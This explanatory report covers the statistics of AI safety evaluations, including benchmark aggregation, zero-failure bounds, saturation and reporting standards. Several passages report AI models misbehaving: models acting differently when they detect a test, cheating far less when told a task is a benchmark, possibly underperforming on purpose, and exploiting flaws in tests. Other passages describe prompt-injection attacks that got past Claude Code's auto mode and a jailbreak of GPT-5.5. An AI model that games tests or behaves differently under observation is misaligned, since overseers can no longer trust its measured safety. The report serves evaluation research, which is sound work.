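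Average rank avoids circles, but the order of two models can depend on which other models are included. If the evaluator compares only Gemini and GPT-4o, Gemini has the better average rank because it comes first on two benchmarks. Suppose the evaluator then adds Mixtral 8x22B and Mistral Large, which both do worse than GPT-4o on every benchmark but better than Gemini on InjecAgent. Gemini falls from second to fourth on InjecAgent, and GPT-4o now has the better average rank, 1.67 against 2, although neither model's results have changed.

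In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that problems like these are unavoidable. For two or more tests and three or more models, no rule that uses only rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for any combination of rankings that the tests might produce.
- It always gives a consistent overall ranking, without circles.
- If every test puts one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
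- The order of two models depends only on how the tests order those two.
- No single test always decides the result.

Majority voting breaks the second condition, and average rank breaks the fourth. Some rules break the fourth less often than others. Rofin and colleagues started with two systems from GLUE, a set of language tests, and added others one at a time, up to all 30 on the leaderboard. The additions changed the order of existing systems an average of about eight times per run under a rule equivalent to average rank, and about three times under the Copeland rule, which counts how many rivals a system beats and loses to by majority.

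The simplest way around Arrow's theorem is to combine the scores themselves, since the theorem applies only to rules based on rankings. In the same experiment, adding models never changed the order of the existing ones under an arithmetic or geometric mean. But the evaluator then has to decide how many points on one test are worth a point on another, which rankings were supposed to avoid. Putting the tests on a common scale can also make the order depend on which models are included. If the evaluator rescales each test so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 100, adding a very bad model changes the other models' scores and can reorder them.

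### More varied tests, less stable rankings

In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) studied this problem in both benchmarks that combine scores and those that combine rankings. They measured each benchmark's diversity, which is how much its tests disagreed about the order of the models, and how much irrelevant changes affected its overall ranking. Social Foundations of Computation's *BenchBench* (2024), a software package based on this research, gives two examples of such changes: adding weak models and changing a metric in ways that shouldn't matter.

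Zhang and Hardt found that more diverse benchmarks were more sensitive to trivial changes, across seven benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine rankings. This makes sense because almost any rule for combining tests will reproduce an order that all the tests agree on. When the tests disagree, models that are good at different things can end up close together, and small changes can swap them.

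The trade-off is especially troublesome for safety. Evaluators want tests of many different harms, because a model can be good at refusing to help with fraud but bad at protecting privacy. But the broader the set of tests, the more the overall ranking is likely to depend on details of the method. Five nearly identical tests of harmful requests could produce a stable ranking, but it would cover only one kind of safety.

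A more optimistic reply to Arrow is to drop the first condition, since a rule doesn't need to work for every imaginable combination of rankings if real tests produce only some of them. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, describe three patterns in which majority voting always gives a consistent ranking. In the easiest to picture, called single-peaked, the models can be arranged in one line so that each metric ranks one position highest and ranks models lower the further they are from it in either direction. The other two patterns restrict how the models divide into groups and how far apart the rankings can be.

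If rankings are single-peaked, at least one of any three models never comes last among the three. In the example above, Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o each come last on one benchmark, so the rankings are not single-peaked.

Gordienko and colleagues checked how common the pattern is in results from a knowledge test with 57 subjects, using measures such as accuracy, speed and answer length. They tried 3,486 combinations of models and measures, and the pattern held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of them, or about 41%. But it also often fails, and in 51 of the 57 subjects they found sets of three measures that produced a cycle in majority voting.

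A single ordering of models from most permissive to strictest probably won't fit all safety tests, because analysis of safety benchmarks with item response theory pointed to two or three traits instead of one. Safety tests might fit the pattern if models differed only in strictness and each test gave its highest scores to models at a certain level of strictness.

Even where it fits, a consistent ranking isn't necessarily a good one. With an odd number of tests, the majority winner is the model ranked first by the middle test in the line. Adding tests of harmful requests moves the middle towards strictness and adding tests of over-refusal moves it back, so an evaluator who chooses the tests is also choosing the weights.

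### Safety scores that measure capability

A composite can also rise for reasons that have little to do with safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether benchmarks presented as measuring safety were actually measuring how capable models were. They combined each model's results on capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning, into a single capability score. To do this they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination that captures the most variation between models. For 26 chat models, it captured about 71% of that variation. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark.

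Many of the correlations were high. MT-Bench, which tests how well models answer questions over several messages, had a correlation of 79% with capability. Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, had a correlation of 62%. Capability benchmarks averaged about 68%, so MT-Bench measured capability about as well as a typical capability test. Ren and colleagues warned of "safetywashing", where developers could train a bigger model, watch its "safety" scores rise, and present ordinary progress as safety research.

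The finding depends partly on what counts as a safety benchmark. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measure whether people like a model's answers, which few people would now call safety. A test that correlates with capability can still be useful. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause accidents, so a test of accidents should show some correlation. But such a test can't show on its own whether a developer has done anything for safety beyond making the model more capable.

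Later studies found weaker links, mostly using tests of what models do when they have a chance to cause harm:

- *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures models' inclination towards dangerous behaviour, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and ratings on Chatbot Arena. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest ratings and was also among the most inclined to behave dangerously.
- Wang and colleagues measured how often models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. In their first set of 21 models, those that did better on tests of knowledge did worse on this (a correlation of −0.44). In a larger set of 40 models, the correlation was only −0.16, and the difference between the two sets could be due to chance.
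- For resistance to jailbreaks, the same researchers found a correlation with knowledge of +0.08 among 21 models and +0.34 among 41.

Ren and colleagues claimed in 2024 that many safety benchmarks track capability, not that all do, so these results don't refute their finding. The choice of score can matter as much as the choice of test. On R-Judge, accuracy averaged over unsafe and harmless records correlated at +0.71 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the share of harmless records that models recognised as harmless correlated at only +0.16.

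Small samples can also mislead. Wang and colleagues first found a correlation of −0.64 between R-Judge and AgentHarm scores among seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was +0.02 among 18 models. An evaluator who had chosen weights to balance the two scores would have been correcting for a trade-off that probably didn't exist.

Lack of capability can also raise a safety score. AgentHarm counts a harmful task as safely handled if the model tries to do it and fails. Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models, 0.89, and the second-lowest score on GPQA, a difficult science test. It also recognised only 4% of the harmless records in R-Judge. Its AgentHarm score may partly reflect tasks it attempted but failed to complete. If an evaluator averages a test that weak models can pass through incompetence with one that strong models pass through knowledge, the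 two effects may cancel out, and the average could stay the same even though the models and their dangers have changed.

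## What a perfect or near-perfect score shows

The meaning of a perfect score depends on the test. If a chatbot refuses every harmful request in a test, the evaluator still has to estimate how often it might fail on other requests. If a dozen chatbots score between 97% and 100%, the test may no longer distinguish between them. On a test of a dangerous ability, such as hacking, a perfect score is a bad result, because the developer hoped to show that the model lacked the ability.

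### No failures in n tries

A system with a true failure rate of p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing all n independent test requests.

Many failure rates are compatible with a clean record. The evaluator can exclude only those that would make the record very unlikely, which by convention means a chance below 5%. The highest rate that remains is the solution to:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

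When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. FAR.AI used it for its $14,200 figure.

Medical researchers have discussed the rule since at least 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. They need it because a drug trial may record no cases of a side effect that later appears in patients. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against concluding from such a trial that "the drug was safe", and recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. Thoroughness matters in AI tests too, because if a judge catches only three quarters of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is a third higher than the one the rule gives.

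*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* applies the rule to AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful requests. If a system has no failures on the list, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. The table shows how often a system would have no failures by chance.

| True failure rate | 250 requests | 520 requests | 2,100 requests | 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
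| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | Almost 0% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

Zero failures in 520 requests is strong evidence against a failure rate of 1% but almost no evidence against a rate of 0.01%. It also distinguishes better between high failure rates than between low ones. The result is about 14 times as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. Whether a perfect score is reassuring therefore depends on the failure rate people can tolerate.

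### 720 runs or 72 scenarios

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code, its coding agent. In this mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky) approves or blocks risky actions that the user previously had to approve. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator. The testers wrote 72 scenarios containing hidden instructions for the agent to do something harmful, such as leak private data, and ran each scenario ten times. None of the 720 attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

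With n = 720, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.4% on the failure rate. But the 720 runs are ten runs of each of 72 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario aren't independent. If every scenario either always works or never works, the last nine runs of each add nothing, so the evaluator has only 72 independent results and the bound is about 4%.

The right bound depends on the quantity being estimated. If the runs differ only because of the model's randomness, 0.4% is a valid bound on the average success rate for those 72 scenarios. For new scenarios of the same kind, 4% is the safer figure, and it holds no matter how similar the ten runs of each scenario are.

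Survey statisticians have a rough formula for cases in between:

effective number of runs = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ (rho) measures how strongly those runs resemble one another, from 0 for independent runs to 1 for identical ones.

| ρ | Effective number of runs | Approximate upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 379 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
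| 1 | 72 | 4.2% |

An evaluator can't estimate ρ from a test with no failures, because all the results are the same. Another system's failures can give a clue. In the same evaluation, 42 of 720 attacks (5.83%) succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with a similar automatic reviewer. Those successes could have come from as few as five scenarios, which would suggest a high ρ, or from 42 different ones, which would suggest a low ρ.

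The scenarios may also resemble one another. If the 72 were variations on only 12 ideas, the bound for new ideas could be as high as 22%. Other kinds of testing have the same problem. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports that an evaluation procedure raised no false alarms in 20 components, which gives an upper bound of 13.9%. Dividing the same material into 54 finer units lowers the bound to 5.4% without adding any data.

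The zero in Anthropic's test is also weak evidence that auto mode itself works. With all such checks turned off, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average. At that rate, a model without auto mode that faced 720 attacks would let through fewer than one on average, and would have about an even chance of a perfect score. The models' own resistance could therefore explain most of the result.

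Other tests in the announcement measured the classifier more directly. In one, 1,053 paid testers each saw a dangerous command among the routine ones they were asked to approve. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands and auto mode blocked 89%. In another, the classifier missed 7% of synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, even after Anthropic had strengthened it. These results support Anthropic's claim that auto mode is safer than a typical user clicking through prompts, but also show that a system with a perfect score can depend on a part that often fails.

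### An attack from outside the test

The Trajectory Labs attacks were new to the models in the test, but the testers had optimised them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Less than three weeks after the announcement, the security blogger wunderwuzzi (2026) reported a different attack on Opus 5 in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. In a small number of runs with auto mode on, it succeeded 60% to 80% of the time.

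The sample was very small. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* lists three sets of five runs, with three, three and four successes. Even so, if the true rate had been 4%, only about one in 1,700 sets of five runs would have three or more successes. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports Anthropic's position that the behaviour is working as designed, so people may also disagree about what counts as a failure.

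The later attack doesn't contradict the 4% bound, which covers only scenarios like those in the test. The rule of three assumes that the evaluator draws test items at random from the population they want to know about, but someone who designs an attack for a particular system doesn't choose it at random. A test with 72,000 scenarios of the original kind would have given a much lower bound and could still have missed this attack.

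Ordinary use can also differ from a test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* compared the requests in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. By two measures of similarity, the test requests resembled one another more than three times as much as they resembled the real messages. This is partly expected, since most people aren't asking for anything harmful. Real attackers' messages would make a better comparison, but Bandana Kaur, who wrote the paper, knows of no large public collection of them.

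### When the top systems bunch together

A test can stop being useful for comparisons before anyone gets a perfect score. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define a benchmark as saturated when evaluators can't reliably distinguish the best models and those models are approaching the highest score anyone seems able to get. They measure this with an index based on the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅:

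SE = √{[s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / N}

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = e^(−R²)

SE is the standard error, roughly the gap that chance alone would typically produce, and N is the effective number of test items. R compares the actual gap with SE. If the top five models tie, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows, the index falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation "high" from 0.7 and "very high" from 0.9.

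The index was calculated for 60 text benchmarks, covering areas such as knowledge, reasoning and coding. Saturation was high or very high for 29 of them, including 14 where it was very high. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, though the trend was too weak to rule out chance. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, but those with open-ended questions were no less saturated than multiple-choice ones.

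Keeping test questions private gave no clear protection either, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to show that secrecy doesn't help. Developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen, so secrecy can stop it from memorising the answers. Its score can still rise as it gets better at the task.

The figure of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues define N. In the usual formula for a standard error, N would be the number of items in the test. They use its square root instead, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. A test with 2,500 items therefore counts as if it had 50. Suppose the best model scores 99% on such a test and the fifth best scores 97%:

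| Effective number of items | Saturation index | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ignores test size) | 0.99 | Very high |
| 50 (square root of test size) | 0.60 | Moderate |
| 2,500 (actual test size) | Almost 0 | Very low |

When Akhtar and colleagues replaced the square root with the actual number of items, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The benchmarks' ranking from least to most saturated changed much less, with a correlation of 0.92. Their study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated.

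The index also can't show whether a task is solved. It treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so a benchmark on which the top five models all score 30% gets the same index as one on which they all score 99%. A better model could make the first benchmark useful again, but the second has little room left for higher scores.

### From 98% to 99%

Log-odds make small differences near the top of a percentage scale easier to see. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

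log-odds = ln[p / (1 − p)]

In this formula p is the success rate.

| Change in score | Failures per 100 | Odds of success | Increase in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 50% to 51% | From 50 to 49 | From 1 to 1.04 | 0.04 |
| From 98% to 99% | From 2 to 1 | From 49 to 99 | 0.70 |

Measured in log-odds, an improvement from 98% to 99% is nearly 18 times as large as one from 50% to 51%. It can also matter much more in practice. If an agent has to complete 100 steps in a row without a mistake, and gets each step right 98% of the time, independently, it finishes 13% of its tasks. At 99%, it finishes 37%. At either 50% or 51%, it would almost never finish.

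For separate requests, percentage points still indicate harm better than log-odds do, because both improvements prevent the same number of failures. Log-odds also have no finite value at 100%, so they can't describe a perfect score.

Errors in a test's answer key limit how well log-odds can distinguish systems with near-perfect scores. Suppose the key is wrong for 1% of items. A system that answers 99% of questions correctly makes ten times as many mistakes as one that answers 99.9% correctly. But both also lose marks for correct answers to the faulty items, so they score about 98% and 98.9%. Their apparent failure rates are therefore about 2% and 1.1%, and the first system appears to fail less than twice as often as the second.

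On the same test, a system that scores 99.5% must have matched some of the key's wrong answers, perhaps because it saw the key in training. In log-odds, the rise from 99% to 99.5% would look like another large improvement. Before using log-odds near the top of a scale, an evaluator therefore has to check that errors in the key are much rarer than the systems' own mistakes. In a safety test, the judge's false alarms cause the same problem.

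Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they studied. These problems include wrong answer keys and other faults, such as test questions that leaked into training data, so the number of benchmarks with wrong keys may be well below 40.

### Too good to rule out danger

To show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, a developer needs a test that the model fails. If the model passes every task, its ability could be just above the level the hardest task requires or far above it, and the score would be the same.

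Suppose a company wants to show that a model is below a danger threshold for hacking. It has 50 exercises, all easier than the attacks that the threshold describes. A model below the threshold has a 90% chance of solving all 50, and a model above it has a 99% chance. These numbers are invented, but they show what the company can learn:

| Result | Chance if below the threshold | Chance if above | What the result favours |
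|---|---|---|---|
| Solves all 50 | 90% | 99% | Above, by a factor of 1.1 |
| Fails at least one | 10% | 1% | Below, by a factor of 10 |

If the company had thought there was a 30% chance that the model was above the threshold, a perfect score would raise that to only about 32%. The score doesn't show that the model is dangerous, but the company can no longer use the test to show that it isn't. The company has to find other evidence or assume that the model is dangerous, as OpenAI did when it couldn't rule out "Critical" hacking abilities in Astra.

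A poor result can rule out danger only if a dangerous model would have done better. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends checking this with a positive control, a model already known to have the ability. If the control fails too, the problem may be the tasks or how the testers ran them. Even with a good control, a poor result can be misleading, because some models can recognise a test and deliberately do badly.

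Evaluators must also consider how many tries a model would get in the real world. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, analyse dangerous tasks that an agent has to complete in several steps, such as setting up its own infrastructure. In one example, the task has four steps. Testers start the agent at the beginning of each step ten times, and it fails all 40 attempts.

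They then use the clean record to calculate how many attempts at individual steps the agent could make before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, with 97.5% confidence. The result is at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. The results differ because an agent that keeps its progress needs one success at each step, at any time, whereas one that starts again needs four successes in a row.

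Both figures assume that the agent can't skip a step and never has a better chance at any step than it had in the test. The test can't confirm either assumption. The second could be false if the agent learns from its failures or gets help from a person.

### Bigger, harder, newer or retired

Adding test items makes a perfect score more informative, but the number needed grows quickly. To lower the upper bound on the failure rate from AdvBench's 0.57% to 0.01%, an evaluator needs about 30,000 independent requests without a failure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* treats 100,000 requests as a practical limit and argues that, for failures too rare to detect with that many, developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

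Using better attackers can be a more efficient way to gather evidence of safety than sending more requests. In the paper's hypothetical example, an expert campaign would break 90% of unsafe systems and only 10% of acceptable ones, so it is nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable system as against an unsafe one. An evaluator using a fixed list of requests would need about 4,400 clean results to get equally strong evidence that a system's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. However, the whole campaign counts as one trial, even if the expert sends hundreds of messages, because each message builds on the last. Evaluators also need to try the campaign on systems already known to be unsafe or acceptable to find out whether the 90% and 10% figures are realistic.

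When scores crowd near the top of a benchmark, adding harder items is usually more useful than adding more of the same kind, because items are most informative when their difficulty is close to the models' ability. But a test of dangerous abilities also needs tasks that current models can't do. These tasks don't help rank those models, but they let a developer show that a model is still below a threshold.

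Writing harder questions takes people with rare expertise. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, assume that the cost rises faster and faster as AI improves, and support this with pay data from micro1, a platform for expert workers. Data from one vendor is limited evidence, but the general problem is plausible. As questions get harder, fewer people can write them or check the answers, and experts are more likely to disagree about the right answer. Harder questions can therefore add errors to the answer key at the point when evaluators need it to be more accurate.

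Renewing a test helps when developers have had time to train on it or when its attacks were designed for older models. Akhtar and colleagues suggest adding new items regularly and rotating hidden ones. Esposito and Zhang also favour a secret pool of live items, with public rules for how evaluators write and use them. But a system's score may change between versions just because the new items are easier or harder. Keeping some old items in each version makes the versions easier to compare, though developers have had the most time to train on those items.

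Replacing tests is also a continuing expense. Less than 18 months after the release of SuperGLUE, a language test that followed an easier one called GLUE, AI systems did better on it than people. Esposito and Zhang recommend public funding for replacements. They argue that private companies will spend too little, because a good test benefits everyone who relies on its scores while its maker collects only part of that value.

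Retiring a test takes the least work. Akhtar and colleagues advise designers to decide in advance when they will do it, and note that saturation can be good news if the test was valid and models have really mastered the task. But an update can make a model worse at something it used to do well, so a developer has reason to keep running an old safety test as a basic check, even when it is no longer useful for ranking models. Retiring a test of a dangerous ability is riskier because, if nothing harder replaces it, the developer has no test left that could show the next model to be below the threshold.

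## What a report should state

A report should state the judge's error rates and the number of independent tries, because readers need them to correct for the judge's errors and to work out what a clean record rules out. Researchers often leave these details out. Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmark papers gives an idea of how well researchers support their results.

### Inside the 445 papers

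The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, a language model screened out all but 522, and 29 experts kept 445 of those. The experts then recorded how each paper supported its claims.

| What the paper contained | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to | 53.4% |
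| Comparison with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Comparison with people's performance | 32.4% |
| Comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

These percentages are approximate. For the 46 papers that had two expert readers, agreement between the readers averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only about 8% of the benchmarks were about alignment, the category that includes harmlessness. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so 16% isn't an estimate of how often AI developers put error bars on their safety scores.

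*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous abilities, reports similar gaps in developers' own reports. One of its examples is a biology benchmark that OpenAI changed from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. The change may have made the test better, but readers need to know about it because the two formats measure different things. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) illustrates the difference by asking for the capital of Laos, first with no options and then with a choice of London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane.

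Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist for people who design benchmarks. They don't expect every benchmark to meet every item, but they recommend that designers publish the completed checklist as an appendix and explain any items they skipped.

### What four guides ask for

Several organisations have published advice on testing and reporting. These four guides differ mainly in what they cover:

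| Guide | Intended users | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues | Developers, and outsiders who check their reports | Reporting of benchmarks for chemical and biological abilities | Whether the test itself was good |
| Best-practice guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Outside evaluators who use existing tests | Automatically graded tests, mostly of ability | Interpreting results, testing safeguards, AI agents, how likely a model is to misbehave |
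| OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) | Outside evaluators of the most capable models | Abilities, safeguards and comparisons between models | How to test whether a model is inclined to misbehave |
| Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) | People who design, run and report safety tests | How likely a model is to cause or contribute to harm, and how severe that harm would be | Tests of specific abilities |

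All four tie a result to the claim it is supposed to support. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to name the threat that a test is relevant to, and the network wants evaluators to define the property they are measuring before they start. Anthropic says that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a particular set of tests. Readers therefore need to know which tests were used.

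STREAM and the network's guide also agree that developers who use an automatic judge should say whether they compared it with human graders. The network adds that the comparison should use a representative sample of responses.

OpenAI's playbook puts more emphasis on how much help a model gets during a test, including help from the "harness", the software that gives a model tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry. OpenAI recommends using the strongest realistic harness to find out what a model can do, and keeping the harness and budget fixed when comparing two models. In one set of hacking tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a tenfold increase in the amount of text a model could process improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI wants evaluators to state that a score like that is a lower bound on the model's ability.

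OpenAI suggests its own open-source harness, Codex CLI, as one way to compare coding agents on equal terms. But a developer's harness may suit its own models best, so an evaluator who uses Codex CLI should check whether the ranking holds with another harness.

OpenAI also asks evaluators to look for successes that shouldn't count. For example, METR estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured by the time a person would need. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. After reviewers disqualified runs in which the model had exploited a flaw in the test, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Reporting both figures shows readers how much the result depends on the reviewers' judgement.

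STREAM has the most extensive guidance on interpreting results, a topic the network's guide excludes. It says developers should state which results would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability. They should also state what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong, whether they wrote this down before testing, how long they had to study the results before release, and whether there was any notable disagreement.

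Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a model released in November 2026, shows why those statements would help. In one exercise, teams prepared reports with the model's assistance, and graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached its higher threshold for biological weapons, but wanted to know what kind of higher number would have met that threshold. If the next model's figure is 30 days, readers won't know whether that is too high.

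STREAM still lets the developer choose which result counts as dangerous. A developer could set a very lenient threshold, but readers could at least see it and object.

### With the safeguards on and off

Like the earlier versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with stronger and looser safeguards, respectively, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The model can therefore get very different scores on a hacking test depending on which safeguards are in place.

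Suppose a model completes 70 of 100 hacking tasks with its safeguards off and 3 with them on. The result with safeguards off indicates what the model could do for someone who stole it or got past the safeguards, while the other indicates what an ordinary user could get by asking. If a developer published only the result with safeguards on, a capable model would look incapable, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that such a model may turn out to be more dangerous once people discover jailbreaks. Publishing only the result with safeguards off would not show readers how well the product is protected.

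To measure how hard it is to get from 3 to 70, which neither number shows, an evaluator has to attack the safeguards. OpenAI asks for a description of the attacker and the effort allowed. In one such test, the UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied.

"Safeguards" can also refer to several layers of protection. A developer can train the model to refuse, give it safety instructions, and add filters that block some of its inputs or outputs. The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos as having "more permissive" safeguards in one place and "no safeguards" in another. Mythos 5.1 still refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models, so "no safeguards" can't mean that it had no protection. Anthropic also tests a "helpful-only" version, which is meant to have none.

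Safety instructions alone can change a model's results. Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's own website, where the company gives it such instructions. A report therefore has to list which safety layers were on during the evaluation, as STREAM requires.

On a test of political and social influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and used simulated people. Those are good reasons not to conclude either that the model crossed the threshold or that it didn't. Readers also need to know how a developer responds to an inconclusive result, such as whether it takes precautions, as OpenAI did with Astra.

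### When the model notices the test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and reduced pollution while it lasted. The measurements were accurate, but they were a poor guide to the cars' emissions on the road. An AI model can also behave differently when it detects a test, even if nobody programmed it to.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, criticises how Anthropic reported this problem for Mythos 5.2. As part of an automated audit of the model's behaviour, an investigator with tools for examining the model's internal states reviewed each transcript. A judge then rated how far the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect what it did. The ratings had these meanings:

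| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | No sign of test awareness |
| 2 to 5 | Weak evidence, or awareness with no link to anything the model did |
| 6 to 10 | Evidence linking the awareness to a concrete choice or action |

Anthropic reported that 43% of transcripts had a rating of 6 or more for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

It would be a mistake to conclude that Mythos 5.2 was unaware of the test in the other 57%. Those transcripts include some where the model may have clearly recognised the test but the investigator found no link to its actions. The cut at 6 also treats a 6 and a 10 as the same. Two models with very different ratings can therefore get the same headline figure, as in this invented example:

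| Rating | Model X: transcripts out of 100 | Model Y: transcripts out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5 |
| 2 to 5 | 7 | 52 |
| 6 or 7 | 40 | 8 |
| 8 to 10 | 3 | 35 |
| Reported share (6 or more) | 43% | 43% |

Model Y shows at least some sign of awareness in 95 transcripts and model X in only 50. X's figure is also more sensitive to how strict the judge is. If a slightly stricter judge scored every transcript one point lower, all of X's 6s would fall below the cutoff.

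A cut at 6 is reasonable because the ratings only put transcripts in order, which makes an average hard to interpret, and because the definition changes at 6 from awareness to awareness that affects behaviour. Anthropic could keep the cut and also publish the number of transcripts at each rating, which would take one small table.

Readers also need the number of transcripts. Chance could easily produce the gap between 43% and 36% with 100 transcripts per model, but very probably wouldn't with 1,000.

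cheema's other criticism is more serious. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how test awareness changed the model's behaviour, either in direction or in size. Suppose an audit finds misbehaviour in 2% of transcripts, and the model's awareness of the test affects its choices in 43%. If all the misbehaviour is in the other 57%, the model misbehaves in about 3.5% of those, and the audit makes it look safer than it is. If all the misbehaviour is in the 43%, perhaps because the model treats an obvious test as a game, the audit makes it look more dangerous than it is. The two published numbers would be the same in both cases.

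It is better to run the same scenario twice, changing only what the model believes about it, than to sort transcripts by awareness, because the scenarios that look most like tests may also be the most tempting. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tried this with a task designed to tempt models to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

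| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Without the line, Fable 5.2 looks more honest than its predecessor. But the sharp fall when the line was present suggests that some of that honesty may depend on whether the model thinks somebody is checking. Fable 5.2 did cheat on a different task with an exploitable flaw that wasn't designed as a trap.

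peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. It covers a single tempting task, and the model may have read the extra line as a hint about what the testers wanted. The experiment also makes the model more suspicious, whereas a developer who wants to predict behaviour in real use has to make it less so. Still, a developer with far more resources could run many such pairs and publish the differences.

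Apollo Research's test of GPT-5.5, described in OpenAI's playbook, is better reported. The testers led the model to believe that high scores might cause its developer to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. GPT-5.5 still answered almost everything correctly, so there was little sign that it was underperforming on purpose. But its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of test awareness in 52% of these samples, compared with 0% in the versions used for comparison. Because Apollo Research reported both results, readers can be reassured by the behaviour but still interpret it cautiously.

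Apollo Research's 52% and Anthropic's 43% aren't comparable, because Apollo looked for awareness in the model's written reasoning, while Anthropic looked at internal states and counted only awareness linked to a choice. A high figure of either kind isn't bad in itself, since a model that notices every test but behaves the same regardless would give trustworthy results.

### What a report can keep secret

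Some details of a safety test, such as the exact wording that got past a filter, would help attackers. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave these details out of the report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the report.

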